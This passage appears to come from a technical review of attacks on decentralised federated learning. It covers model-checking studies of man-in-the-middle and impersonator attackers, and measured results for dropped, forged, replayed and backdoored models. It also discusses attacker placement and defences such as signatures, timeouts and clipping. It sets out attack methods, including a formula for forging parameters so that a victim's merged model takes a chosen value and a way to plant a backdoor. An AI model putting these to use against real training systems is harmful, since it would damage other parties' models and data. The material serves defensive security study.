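The second study avoids most of these problems by asking a simpler question. Jamroga and Kim translated the 2023 code by hand for UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for temporal logic, and replaced the search for a plan with a fixed plan, in which the impersonator always sends a model of the lowest quality. They then checked a claim about every run. In plain words, it is:

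*In every reachable state, at least one honest peer either has not finished or has a quality below 2.*

The formula means that the honest peers never all finish with models of quality 2. It explicitly excludes the impersonated peer and specifies the threshold, while the first study is unclear on both points.

Jamroga and Kim summarise the claim as "at least one AI agent is compromised" on all runs. "Compromised" is a strong word for a peer that may have missed the top quality by only a point, or may still be working. They do not print "true" next to the measurements, but they call the formula verified, and the simplified formal models they used for the larger rings can only confirm such a claim, not refute it.

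For a ring, a short argument shows why the claim holds under the average rule:

1. Before it can finish, the impersonator's neighbour has to merge a model of quality 0.
2. Its own model has a quality of at most 2 at that point.
3. The merged model therefore has a quality of at most 1.
4. Whenever this neighbour has finished, its quality is below the goal.

The argument holds regardless of how much data anyone gathers, how well anyone trains or how many peers there are. It also holds under the minimum rule. Under the maximum rule, it fails at step 3 and the claim is false, because every honest peer could train up to quality 2 and keep it. The UPPAAL version must therefore have merged by the average or the minimum, even though the text of the 2023 paper gives the maximum rule.

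This study also has no test without an attacker, but the result is again easy to work out. If all peers are honest, they can all train to quality 2, exchange models and finish there, so the claim holds only because of the impersonator.

This fixed plan works, which shows that the impersonator can succeed, as hold-one was meant to establish. If it had failed, that would not have shown the attack to be impossible, because a cleverer plan might still have worked. Nobody has published a comparable test for the man-in-the-middle.

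Fixing the plan also saves a lot of computation. With four honest peers and the impersonator, UPPAAL searched about 21 million states in 123 seconds on a laptop processor, while the corresponding test in STV took about seven hours on a far larger machine. The comparison is rough because the STV version had more than four times as many states, but most of the saving comes from not having to search for a plan.

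### Leaving variables out

UPPAAL also ran out of memory with a sixth participant. To get past this limit, Jamroga and Kim used state abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the claim being checked. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a method in which the user picks variables to remove and a program rewrites the formal model without them.

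Take the counter for how much data a peer has gathered. When a peer stops gathering, the original formal model uses the counter to decide whether its data is incomplete, complete or too much. The program removes the counter as follows:

1. It works out which values the counter could have at each point in the peer's routine. When the peer stops gathering, these are 0, 1 and 2.
2. It replaces every step that uses the counter with one copy for each of those values.
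3. It deletes the counter.

A peer that stops gathering can now end up in any of the three categories, whatever it did before. The new version has far fewer states, but it also allows runs that the original doesn't, such as one in which a peer gathers nothing and ends up with too much data. A version that keeps all the original runs and may add others is called a may-abstraction. If a claim about every run is true in the may-abstraction, it is also true in the original, but a claim that is false there may still be true in the original, because the run that breaks it may be one of the added ones.

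The method can also produce a must-abstraction, which contains only steps that the original also has. So if a claim about every run is false in the must-abstraction, it is also false in the original. A claim that is true in the abstraction may still fail in the original, on a run that the abstraction left out.

The program rewrites the short description of each peer, so it never has to build the huge combined system. In the second study, Jamroga and Kim removed every variable from the honest peers except quality. With five participants, this cut the 21 million states to about 150,000, and the largest system they could check grew from five participants to seven. They could remove so much because the reason the claim holds involves only quality, as explained above.

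### Twenty-seven variants and three properties

In the third and broadest study, Jamroga and colleagues combined three attacker settings (none, man-in-the-middle and impersonator) with three topologies and three merge rules, giving 27 variants, and tried each with different numbers of peers. They gave up strategic logic so that UPPAAL could handle these richer formal models, and checked three claims about every run.

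**Deadlock-freeness.** The system should never reach a state from which no step is possible. The formula they print is

AG(false → AF(some peer is in its "wait" state))

where a peer enters the "wait" state after it has finished sharing, and can stay there as long as it likes. As printed, the formula is true of every system, even one that is completely stuck, because an implication with a false premise is always true. Jamroga and colleagues report cases in which the property failed, so they must have checked something else. Most likely the word should be "true", which would mean that from every reachable state, every run leads to a moment when some peer has finished. That does rule out deadlock. The mistake is also in Jamroga and colleagues' own copy of the paper, so the publisher did not introduce it, and Kim (2024), in *Formal Methods For Analysis Of Secure, Reliable, And Verifiable Voting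 Schemes*, reprints the formula unchanged.

The corrected version is still weak, because one finished peer that idles forever satisfies it, no matter how long the others wait for a model. A man-in-the-middle can starve a peer by withholding the model it needs, and checking this property would not detect it. Jamroga and colleagues name starvation-freeness, a much stronger requirement, as a topic for later work.

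**Eventually-win.** Every run should reach a moment at which the peers' average quality is above 0:

AF(average quality > 0)

This property failed in every test, with and without an attacker. UPPAAL quickly found counterexamples. The paper does not print one, but one is obvious from its rules. All the peers skip data gathering and learning, so every model keeps its initial quality of 0. An impersonator can join in by forging a model of quality 0. The property fails because honest peers are allowed to be idle, so we learn nothing about either attacker from the result. The nine variants with a man-in-the-middle did not need a test, since that attacker only adds runs and cannot remove the counterexample.

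**Flawless-wins.** The third property leaves out the idle peers. Whenever every honest peer's most recent training went well, the average quality of the honest peers should at some point be above 0. In the formula, "flawless" means that every honest peer's training record currently reads "properly trained":

AG(flawless → AF(flawless → average quality > 0))

The second "flawless" releases the system from its obligation if some peer later trains badly.

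An AF claim says that something eventually happens on every run. By default, UPPAAL also considers runs that stop while a step is still possible, so an AF claim can fail just because a run stops too early. Jamroga and colleagues corrected the formulas for these claims by adding a clock condition that forces every run to continue as long as some step is possible. The condition also forces the man-in-the-middle to deliver a model it holds if every peer is waiting for one, because no other step is possible. The attacker can withhold a model permanently only if something else in the system keeps taking steps, such as a finished peer that idles.

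### Reading the results

Jamroga and colleagues present the results for each property as a cube of 27 circles, with one direction each for the attacker, the topology and the merge rule. A black circle means that the property held for every number of peers they tried, a half-filled circle that it held for some numbers, and an empty circle that it held for none. In words, the three cubes come to this:

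| Property | No attacker | Man-in-the-middle | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock-freeness | Failures only in one-peer trees | Failures only in one-peer trees | Failures only with one peer |
| Eventually-win | Failed every time | Failed every time | Failed every time |
| Flawless-wins | Held every time | Held every time | Failures only with one peer |

The paper's explanation also mistakenly limits the failures of the first and second properties to networks with one peer. The next paragraph reports that the second property failed in all cases, so the limit must apply to the first and third.

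The one-peer failures are not meaningful attacks, because a single peer has nobody to exchange models with. If an impersonator has replaced that peer, the network has no honest peers. "Every honest peer trained flawlessly" is then automatically true, but the average quality of no peers cannot be above 0, which is the only reason flawless-wins fails. In a tree, the lone peer is a root without children, and deadlock-freeness probably fails there because of how the specification handles that case.

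With at least two peers, the results are the same in all 27 variants. Adding an attacker does not change them, and neither does switching from the man-in-the-middle to the impersonator, from a ring to a reversed cascade, or from the minimum rule to the maximum.

The study's main advance is the size of the networks it could check. Without abstraction, a laptop with 16 GB of memory could check networks of up to four peers. Jamroga and colleagues tried two abstractions. The lighter removes each peer's record of how complete its data was and how well its training went. The heavier also removes the counters for data and training steps. The next table shows the number of states for flawless-wins in a ring with the average rule and no attacker.

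| Peers | Full formal model | Lighter abstraction | Heavier abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,832 | 81 | 53 |
| 4 | 25,216,704 | 4,851 | 1,995 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 37,790 | 12,014 |
| 8 | Out of memory | 19,059,651 | 2,724,787 |
| 9 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 16,672,836 |
| 10 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

With four peers, the heavier abstraction reduces the number of states by a factor of more than 12,000 and the time from 213 seconds to almost zero. Jamroga and colleagues checked deadlock-freeness for up to eight peers with the lighter abstraction, and flawless-wins for up to nine with the heavier one.

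Checking deadlock-freeness on the heavier abstraction was inconclusive, probably because this abstraction removes the two counters that stop a peer from gathering data or training forever. Without them, it contains runs in which no peer ever finishes. Those runs violate deadlock-freeness even though the original system does not allow them.

The paper also leaves unclear how UPPAAL evaluated flawless-wins. The formula needs the variable that records how well a peer's training went to decide whether the training was flawless, but both abstractions remove that variable. The tool can restrict a removal to certain points in a peer's routine, which might explain this, but the paper mentions no such restriction for these tests.

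Testing small networks cannot prove that a property holds in all larger ones. Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge this and refer to a common conjecture that a property that can fail will often fail in a fairly small network. This conjecture is a reasonable basis for some confidence about deadlock, but it does not help with properties that hold for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

### Why "above 0" cannot separate the attackers

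An average above 0 is very easy to reach. A network of eight peers reaches it if one peer has a model of quality 1 and the other seven have worthless ones. In the earlier four-peer example under the average rule, the impersonator left peer 1 at 0.5 and the man-in-the-middle left it at 1.5, yet both outcomes count as a win.

The word "eventually" makes the requirement even easier to meet, because one moment is enough. Proper training raises a peer's quality to at least 1 before the sharing phase starts. When the last honest peer completes this training, the average is already above 0, and neither attacker has had a chance to affect that peer's new model.

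The formula does apply again at later moments, and there an attacker should be able to break it. Consider a ring of one honest peer and an impersonator under the minimum rule:

1. The honest peer trains properly and reaches quality 1.
2. It merges a forged model of quality 0 and drops to 0.
3. It finishes and idles forever. Its record still reads "properly trained".

From step 2 on, the training counts as flawless and the average stays at 0, so this run violates the printed formula. Yet Jamroga and colleagues report no failure with two peers. They say that, for technical reasons, they had to ignore runs on which peers keep idling in the "wait" state, which probably explains the discrepancy. The printed formula contains no such exception, so the formal models may have enforced it in some other way.

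If the honest peer cannot idle forever, it has to train again. Either that training goes well and raises its quality to at least 1, or it goes badly and the property no longer requires the peer to reach that level. The property then holds whatever the impersonator sends, in any topology and under any merge rule. That would explain why the results are so uniform, and it would mean that they are not evidence of resistance to attack, even though the property held every time.

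A claim that separates the two attackers must concern how an exchange changes quality, not whether quality is ever positive. One candidate is that no honest peer should leave a sharing phase with lower quality than the worst honest model had at its start. Under the minimum or average rule, an impersonator can break this with one forgery, but a man-in-the-middle without an old model cannot. Another candidate is the earlier guarantee that each peer in a ring receives only models that the peer before it sent. A man-in-the-middle breaks this by redirecting one model, but an impersonator's forgery does not break it.

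Both claims are about every run, so UPPAAL could check them if the researchers added a variable or two to record the starting qualities and the origin of each model. An abstraction could not remove these variables, and they would increase the number of states, so the researchers might have to test fewer peers. None of the three studies checked either claim.

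## What happens with real models

In the formal models, a merge combines two quality numbers into one. A real merge averages parameters, and the quality of the result depends on what the averaged parameters compute. A single number represents this fairly well for simple models but can be badly wrong for neural networks. When it is wrong, redirecting genuine models can do harm that is impossible in the formal models.

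### When averaging is safe

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)², so the best value is 3. One peer has *w* = 1 and a loss of 4, and another has *w* = 4 and a loss of 1. Averaging their parameters gives *w* = 2.5 and a loss of 0.25, which is lower than either peer's loss.

This loss function is convex: a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any convex loss *f* and any two sets of parameters *a* and *b*,

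*f*((*a* + *b*)/2) ≤ (*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*))/2 ≤ max(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second holds because an average can't exceed the larger of two numbers. The bound still holds after repeated merging, since every merged model is a weighted average of the peers' starting models. So a man-in-the-middle that redirects these models can't leave any peer with a higher loss than the worst starting model had.

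The lower end of the honest range therefore still holds when models are represented by parameters instead of quality numbers, but the upper end doesn't, because a merged model can be better than all its inputs. None of the three merge rules in the formal models allows this. Linear models like those Hegedűs and colleagues used to test gossip learning normally have convex losses.

The guarantee compares losses on a single set of test data, and a model that does well on its owner's data may be the worst on the receiver's. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose two linear classifiers classify the same three emails, and a positive score means a correct answer. The first scores 1, −3 and 1, and the second scores −3, 1 and 1, so each gets two emails right. Averaging their parameters also averages their scores, which gives −1, −1 and 1. The merged classifier gets only one email right,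 even though its loss is no higher than the larger of the two original losses.

### Two good models that average to a bad one

Neural networks don't have convex losses, and averaging can ruin them completely. A neural network passes its input through hidden units, each of which does a small calculation, and then combines the results. For example, a network with two hidden units should output the absolute value of a number *x*. Each unit multiplies *x* by its own weight and replaces a negative result with 0. The network then adds the two results.

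| Network | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Output for *x* = 3 | Output for *x* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B are both perfect and differ only in which unit computes which function. Each averaged weight lies between the two honest weights, yet the merged network outputs 0 for every input. The formal models would give A and B a quality of 2 each, so the minimum, average and maximum rules would all predict a merged quality of 2.

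The same thing can happen in networks of a realistic size. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a network with *L* hidden layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)^*L* equivalent arrangements, because the units in each layer can be in any order. A single layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵. Two peers that train independently have no reason to end up with the same arrangement, so averaging their models mixes units that do unrelated jobs. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this symmetry a primary obstacle to merging networks that started from different initial weights.

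Reordering the units before averaging can solve the problem. In the example, swapping B's two units turns it into A, so averaging does no harm. Researchers conjectured in 2022 that independently trained networks can generally be reordered so that they lie in one roughly bowl-shaped region of low loss. Every network on a straight line between two of them, including their average, would then perform well. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) builds on this conjecture and reorders models before adding their parameters together.

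Sometimes even the reordering is unnecessary. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), researchers randomly shuffled the units of two trained networks and then averaged the networks. If the networks had enough units per layer, the merged network was accurate whatever the order. The researchers rescaled the merged network's outputs before comparing losses, but rescaling doesn't change which answer the network ranks first, so it can't explain the accuracy. The risk of incompatibility therefore depends on the network's design, and very wide networks may avoid it.

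### Peers that start from different weights

The simplest precaution is to start every peer from the same weights. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, copies of one pretrained network tend to keep their units in matching roles as they train further. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a paper on how sensitive training is to small early differences, also notes that pretrained networks generally stay compatible during further training. But it cites a 2023 finding that random variation in training can leave copies of a language model in separate low-loss regions, so the precaution doesn't always work.

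A server can give every peer the same starting weights, but peers without a server may be unable to agree on them. In *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning*, Badie-Modiri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) had each peer draw its own random weights, then alternate between training and averaging. The networks learned, but only after a long delay in which their loss hardly changed. The delay grew with the number of peers *n* roughly as *n*^*μ*, with *μ* between 0.4 and 1 depending on the task. Going from 16 peers to 64 would make it 1.7 to 4 times as long.

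The delay arises mostly because averaging shrinks the random initial weights. In the first rounds, averaging changes the weights far more than training does. The average of *n* independent random numbers centred on zero is typically 1/√*n* the size of the originals, so 64 peers that average until they agree end up with weights about one eighth of the intended size. Designers choose the size of the initial weights so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers, and weights this small make them fade.

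Badie-Modiri and colleagues fixed this by starting with larger weights. If all *n* peers are equally central in the network, each multiplies its initial weights by √*n*, and averaging then shrinks them to the right size. For other networks, they calculate the factor from the peers' positions.

These peers recover because they keep averaging their models with each other until the models match. After that, they train from nearly the same starting point, and their models stay compatible.

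### How redirection could exploit this

An attacker who wants to cause an incompatible merge needs a genuine model from outside this agreement. Suppose two groups of hospitals use networks of the same design, but each group started from its own pretrained version. The topology allows hospitals to exchange models only within their group, so every ordinary merge works. If a man-in-the-middle swaps a model from one group with a model from the other, two hospitals will each average incompatible networks. Both swapped models are unaltered and would pass any test of their quality.

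Another possible source is an old copy from the first rounds, before the peers agree. In the formal models, this copy would count only as a low-quality model. In practice, its units may also be in the wrong order for the receiver.

If such an attack works, the man-in-the-middle can leave an honest peer, at the end of a sharing phase, with a worse model than any honest peer started with. That breaks the guarantee suggested earlier for telling the two attackers apart. With neural networks, the guarantee therefore distinguishes them only if all the models in circulation are compatible.

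The impersonator can use the same weakness by sending a good network with its units in a different order, which may do as much damage as a bad model or a false quality label. To notice, peers would have to test the merged model, as they do in the phone system of Arapakis and colleagues.

### Withheld models

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two attackers comes from federated learning with a server. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker on the network who blocks some participants' updates from reaching the server. The attacker can't change the updates and, in the realistic version of the attack, can't read them either, because the traffic is encrypted. The attacker wants the shared model to fail on one class of examples, such as images of the digit 0, and to work normally otherwise.

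Only some participants have examples of that class, so the attacker first has to find them:

1. It joins the system as an ordinary participant, so it receives every new version of the shared model.
2. After each round, it measures how much the model's loss has fallen on its own sample of the target class.
3. It credits the whole change to everyone who sent an update in that round. Encryption hides what they sent but not who sent it.
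4. It averages each participant's credits over many rounds and blocks those with the highest scores whenever they take part again.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.3 in a round with participants A, B and C, and rises by 0.1 in a round with B, C and D. A scores 0.3, B and C score 0.1, and D scores −0.1. The scores are rough at first, but participants who have the target class keep appearing in rounds where the loss falls.

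Severi and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and short encyclopedia texts (DBPedia). There were 100 participants for the digits and 60 for each of the other two, and the server picked ten at random in each round. In the tests below, 15 participants had examples of the target class, and the attacker watched encrypted traffic for 30 rounds before it began blocking. The table shows the final accuracy on the target class.

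| Dataset | No attack | 5 random participants blocked | 5 chosen participants blocked | 10 chosen participants blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| DBPedia | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Blocking five participants at random had almost no effect, but blocking five well-chosen ones reduced accuracy on the target class to nearly zero on DBPedia. The attack was weak on EMNIST because, after 30 rounds, the attacker had correctly identified on average only about five of the 15 participants with data for that class, compared with ten on DBPedia. Severi and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks the shared model loses accuracy on the target class whenever none of these participants takes part, which makes them easier to identify.

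An attacker can do damage while watching only part of the network. On FashionMNIST, one that could observe only 20 of the 60 participants cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

Overall accuracy barely changed, falling by about 1% on average under encryption. DBPedia has 14 classes of equal size, so even a 47-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 47/14, or about 3.4 points. A formal model with one quality number per peer would include that small change but not the near-total loss of a class. It would need a separate quality number for each class to represent this attack.

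Badie-Modiri and colleagues also found that random losses do little harm. They connected 64 peers to each other and let each link work only some of the time. With the corrected starting weights, the peers still learned well when most links were down in any given round. So the damage from withholding depends much more on whose models go missing than on how many.

### Dropping compared with forging

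Severi and colleagues also gave their attacker control of some participants, who sent the server forged updates. These participants relabelled their examples of the target class as another class, trained on them, and multiplied the resulting change to the model by ten. The server gave each update a weight of 0.025, so a forged update had an effective weight of 0.25 and could move the shared model a quarter of the way to the version the attacker wanted.

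In 100-round runs on EMNIST, this did more damage than dropping as many participants as the attacker controlled, even when the attacker knew from the start whom to drop.

Limiting the size of each update changes the result, because it removes most of what the forgers gain from multiplying. With such a limit and 15 participants who had the target class, accuracy on that class changed as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy on the target class |
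|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Drop the updates of 7 participants | 0.59 |
| Forge the updates of 7 participants | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Dropping now did more damage (0.21) than forging (0.14), and the two attacks together did 0.40, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. These figures come from unencrypted traffic, where the attacker can test each participant's update and so finds nearly all the right ones to drop. Dropping would have done less damage with encryption.

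The length of training matters too. In runs of 50 rounds, dropping appeared to be more effective than forging. Severi and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't begin to learn a class without some examples of it. They also describe forging without a size limit as devastating in these short runs, so dropping seems to have the advantage only when the limit is in place.

Neither of these attackers quite matches its counterpart in the formal models. The formal impersonator takes one peer's place, while here up to 15 participants forge updates. The formal man-in-the-middle can do more than drop updates. It can also divert them to a different receiver, which is impossible here because a single server receives them all. The server also carries on with whatever arrives, whereas a peer in the formal ring would wait.

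### Replayed and misdelivered models

In a talk with the same title as the paper, co-author Nita-Rotaru (2023) listed four things an attacker can do to messages in a learning system: modify, inject, replay and drop them. The talk presents network experiments only for dropping. A brief search found only one experiment that measures replay, and none in which an attacker on the links delivers peers' unchanged models to the wrong peers.

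*LiteChain* (2025) describes a federated learning system that keeps its records on a blockchain, and tests it against dishonest participants who replay stale models to collect more rewards. With an attack rate of 0.5 and between 50 and 300 devices learning to classify images, LiteChain reached a higher final accuracy than two systems that don't check for duplicates. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. LiteChain also groups devices and merges their models differently from the other two systems, so replay may not account for the whole gap.

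The closest experiment to misdelivery is the "echo attack", a privacy attack that Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) describe in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. A malicious peer takes the model a victim has just sent and sends it back, usually after subtracting an estimate of what the other peers contributed. The victim merges what is mostly its own contribution, so its model comes to rely too heavily on the victim's training data. Someone who examines the model can then tell more easily which records it was trained on.

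Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack quadrupled the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. In a test with 36 peers, the victim's gap was on average about ten times that of the other peers.

Both figures are for the altered version of the victim's model. If the victim is the attacker's only neighbour, the attacker has nothing to subtract and returns an exact copy. Pasquini and colleagues found this somewhat less effective than the altered version, but comparable. The man-in-the-middle could also return an exact copy of a model to its sender.

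Under the formal models, sending a peer an exact copy of its own model would count as harmless, as with any other copied model. In the 36-peer test, however, each peer averaged its own model with those of four neighbours, so such a copy from one neighbour would raise the weight of the peer's own model from one fifth to two fifths.

### Forged parameters can do unlimited damage

In the formal models, quality cannot fall below 0, so under the average rule one forgery can remove at most half of the receiver's quality. Real parameters have no such limit. Pasquini and colleagues' "state-override attack" uses this to let a forger choose exactly what the victim's model will be after the merge.

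Suppose the victim averages three models: its own, an honest neighbour's and the attacker's. For one parameter, the victim has 0.2 and the neighbour has 0.4, and the attacker wants the result to be 5. It sends

3 × 5 − (0.2 + 0.4) = 14.4

and the victim calculates (0.2 + 0.4 + 14.4) / 3 = 5. The attacker does this for every parameter. If it chooses random values, the victim is left with a useless model after one merge, however good its own was.

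To steer the victim's model to an exact target, the attacker has to receive the models of the victim and all its neighbours, then send its own last. If it can't wait, it can use the models from the previous round, with similar results. The impersonator in a one-way ring never receives its victim's model, so it can't hit an exact target. It could still wreck the model by sending enormous numbers, but a receiver that checks the size of what it merges would detect them.

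A forged model can also do harm while appearing to work well. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally except on inputs that carry a hidden mark. A peer that judged it by its overall accuracy would label it high quality, and by that measure the label would be correct.

### Where the forger sits

Many peer-to-peer experiments place malicious peers at random or wherever is convenient. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) kept the attack and the number of attackers the same and changed only the attackers' positions.

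The score for a set of attacker positions measures how much of the attackers' models ends up in everyone else's. Let *W* be the table of weights that peers give each other's models in one round. Its *t*-th power, *W*^*t*, contains the weights after *t* rounds. The score adds up the weights of all malicious peers in each honest peer's model over rounds 1 to *T*, then averages these totals over the honest peers.

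For example, four peers form a ring in which models travel both ways, and one peer is malicious. Each peer averages its own model with its two neighbours'. After one round, the malicious peer's model has a weight of 1/3 in each neighbour and 0 in the peer opposite. After two rounds, its weight is 2/9 in all three. The totals over both rounds are 5/9, 5/9 and 2/9, so the score is 4/9. Trying every possible set of positions would take too long in a large network, so Gabrielli and Tolomei add one attacker at a time wherever it raises the score most, then try moving attackers one by one.

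Their main tests had 50 peers, five of them malicious, and ran for 30 rounds on handwritten digits. In one attack, the malicious peers added the same large distortion to their models every round. In the other, they planted a backdoor by stamping a white square on a fifth of their training images and labelling those images 0. The next table shows the average drop in honest peers' accuracy from the distortion, in percentage points, and the share of stamped images that their models misclassified as 0.

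| Network layout | Accuracy lost, random positions | Accuracy lost, best-connected peers | Accuracy lost, best-scoring positions | Backdoor success, random positions | Backdoor success, best-scoring positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
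| Links only between nearby peers | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

An attacker's position matters most in uneven networks, where randomly placed attackers often end up at peers that send models to few others. Position also matters more for the backdoor than for the distortion. A backdoor is a subtle change that averaging with honest peers' models can dilute, and on a simple ring it survived only a few links from its source. In better-connected layouts, honest peers picked it up and passed it on to peers that had received nothing directly from an attacker.

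A test can make a system look much safer than it is if the attackers are poorly placed in the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier evaluation of BALANCE, a method by which peers reject models too different from their own. The test network had 20 peers, four of them malicious. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of stamped images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the four attackers to better positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%.

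Attackers can do more damage from random or widely spaced positions in a network than from the most central ones. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, compared several placement strategies in networks of 25 peers, five of them malicious, that learned to recognise clothing. In networks with links only between nearby peers, honest peers reached a final accuracy of 34.3% when the attackers held the most central positions, 21.4% when they were placed at random, and 20.6% when they were spread far apart. The most central peers tend to be close together, so they mostly reach the same victims. In networks with a few hubs, central attackers did the most damage, but only by a percentage point or two.

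The malicious peers in that study trained on images they had altered to increase the model's errors, so they had less freedom than an impersonator that can forge any model. Neither placement study tested the formal models' one-way ring, tree or reversed cascade, but their results agree with the earlier calculation that the same forgery harms honest peers far more in a reversed cascade than in a ring.

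Piaseczny and colleagues also let peers and links fail at random after the attackers had taken their positions. In networks with links only between nearby peers, a placement strategy that balances distance and centrality cut final accuracy to 21.9% when failures were rare, but only to 27.6% when they were common. Lost links block forged models as well as honest ones, and positions chosen for the original network may no longer be the best. In networks with a few hubs, attackers at random positions did the most damage in the three harshest of the four failure settings.

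## Which protections work against which attacker

The man-in-the-middle succeeds because a peer cannot tell who made a model, whom the sender meant it for, or when the sender released it. The impersonator succeeds because peers accept any model sent in the replaced peer's name and merge it without knowing how good it is. Protections work by removing these conditions, but most remove only one.

### What a signature proves

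With digital signatures, each peer has a secret key and a public key that everyone knows. The peer uses its secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from each message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The check fails if even one model parameter changes in transit.

An impersonator without a peer's key cannot sign a forged model as that peer. A compromised member has its own key, so its forgeries pass every signature check, but the signature still ties each forgery to one key. For example, if the root of a tree sends its two children different models in the same round, the children can compare the signed copies and prove the deception to everyone else.

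The man-in-the-middle doesn't alter the models it delivers, so their signatures remain valid. In a ring, each peer has only one regular source, so including the sender's name in the signed message is enough to expose a model from the wrong peer. This doesn't work in gossip learning, where any peer may send to any other. The attacker can give peer 7 a model that peer 2 meant for peer 5, and both the name and the signature will be correct.

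### Naming the recipient and the round

Secure email had the same gap. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, calls the attack "surreptitious forwarding". Alice signs the message "The deal is off" and encrypts it for Bob. Bob decrypts it, keeps Alice's signature, and re-encrypts the signed message for Charlie, Alice's next business partner. Charlie sees a valid signature and believes Alice has cancelled their deal.

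The simplest repair is to include the recipient's name in what Alice signs. Researchers proposed this for an earlier standard in 1990, but their text presented the change as signing before encrypting. According to Davis, later standards copied that order but left out the name. Davis adds that the recipient's software must require the proof and warn the user if it is missing.

The signed message should contain the sender, the recipient, the round number and the model. Peer 1 can then reject a model that peer 2 addressed to peer 3. The round number also lets peer 1 reject copies from earlier rounds, which would otherwise pass because both names are correct.

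Gossip peers have no common rounds, but a receiver can use a challenge to detect old messages. It sends a fresh random number with its request, and the sender includes that number in the signed reply, so the reply cannot be older than the request. Numbering each sender's messages and rejecting any number that is not higher than the last one received does not prevent an attacker from delaying messages. If the attacker withholds messages 8, 9 and 10 and delivers number 8 much later, a receiver that last saw number 7 will accept it.

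Peers may not need to build these protections themselves. Davis notes that protocols for live connections, such as TLS, which secures most web traffic, do not have the forwarding flaw. TLS gives each connection its own keys and numbers the messages within it, so a diverted or replayed message fails the check.

None of these measures recovers a missing model. In the four-peer ring with the maximum rule, where only peer 2 starts with quality 2, the man-in-the-middle's swap left the peers with qualities 2, 2, 0 and 0. If peers 1 and 3 reject the misdelivered models and continue with their own, the qualities are 0, 2, 0 and 0. This stops the redirection, but peers 3 and 4 still don't get peer 2's model, and now peer 1 doesn't either.

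### When a model does not arrive

A timeout lets a peer stop waiting and continue with its own model, so one withheld model can't halt the ring. The peer still misses a merge, and the right timeout is hard to choose when honest peers are sometimes slow.

With acknowledgements, the receiver returns a signed receipt, and the sender tries another route if none arrives. The attacker can block the receipt too, so the sender cannot tell whether the model or only the receipt was lost. Resending the model does no harm if the receiver recognises duplicates by their message number.

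A model can take another route only if the network topology provides one. In *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the peers form a ring, but each one sends its model to its next 2*b* successors, where *b* is the largest number of Byzantine nodes the system should tolerate. Each peer therefore keeps the latest models from 2*b* predecessors, at least *b* of them honest. With 100 peers and *b* = 33, this takes 6,600 transfers per round, compared with 100 in a simple ring. The extra links also help against a man-in-the-middle that controls only some of them, but no number of extra links is enough against one that controls every link, as in the formal models.

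Many defences against forged models assume that messages arrive. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), for example, computes the median of many peers' parameters without revealing any individual model, and it tolerates forgeries from just under a quarter of the participants. But it assumes authenticated connections, TLS and a known limit on how long an honest message can take, which together rule out almost everything a man-in-the-middle could do.

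### Limiting what a forged model can do

To defend against a compromised member, peers have to judge the model itself. They can test it on their own data, and *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2025) examines two ways of doing so. In RD-SVM, a peer rejects a model if its loss on the peer's test data is higher than that of the peer's current model. In error-rate-based rejection, a peer merges the models it has received with and without each one, and rejects those that raise the error most.

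With neural networks, it matters whether the receiving peer tests the incoming model alone or the merged model. In the earlier example of two perfect networks with a useless average, the incoming network would pass its test, and only testing the merged model would reveal the problem. Testing the merged model therefore also helps against a man-in-the-middle that redirects genuine but incompatible models.

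Clipping limits how far a received model can be from the receiver's own. If the receiver's parameters are *θ*ᵢ and the incoming ones are *θ*, self-centred clipping replaces *θ* with

*θ*′ = *θ*ᵢ + min(1, *δ* / ‖*θ* − *θ*ᵢ‖) · (*θ* − *θ*ᵢ)

A model within distance *δ* of the receiver's model stays unchanged, and one further away moves in a straight line towards that model until the distance is *δ*.

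With the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the peer sorts the values it has for each parameter, discards the *b* highest and *b* lowest, and averages the rest.

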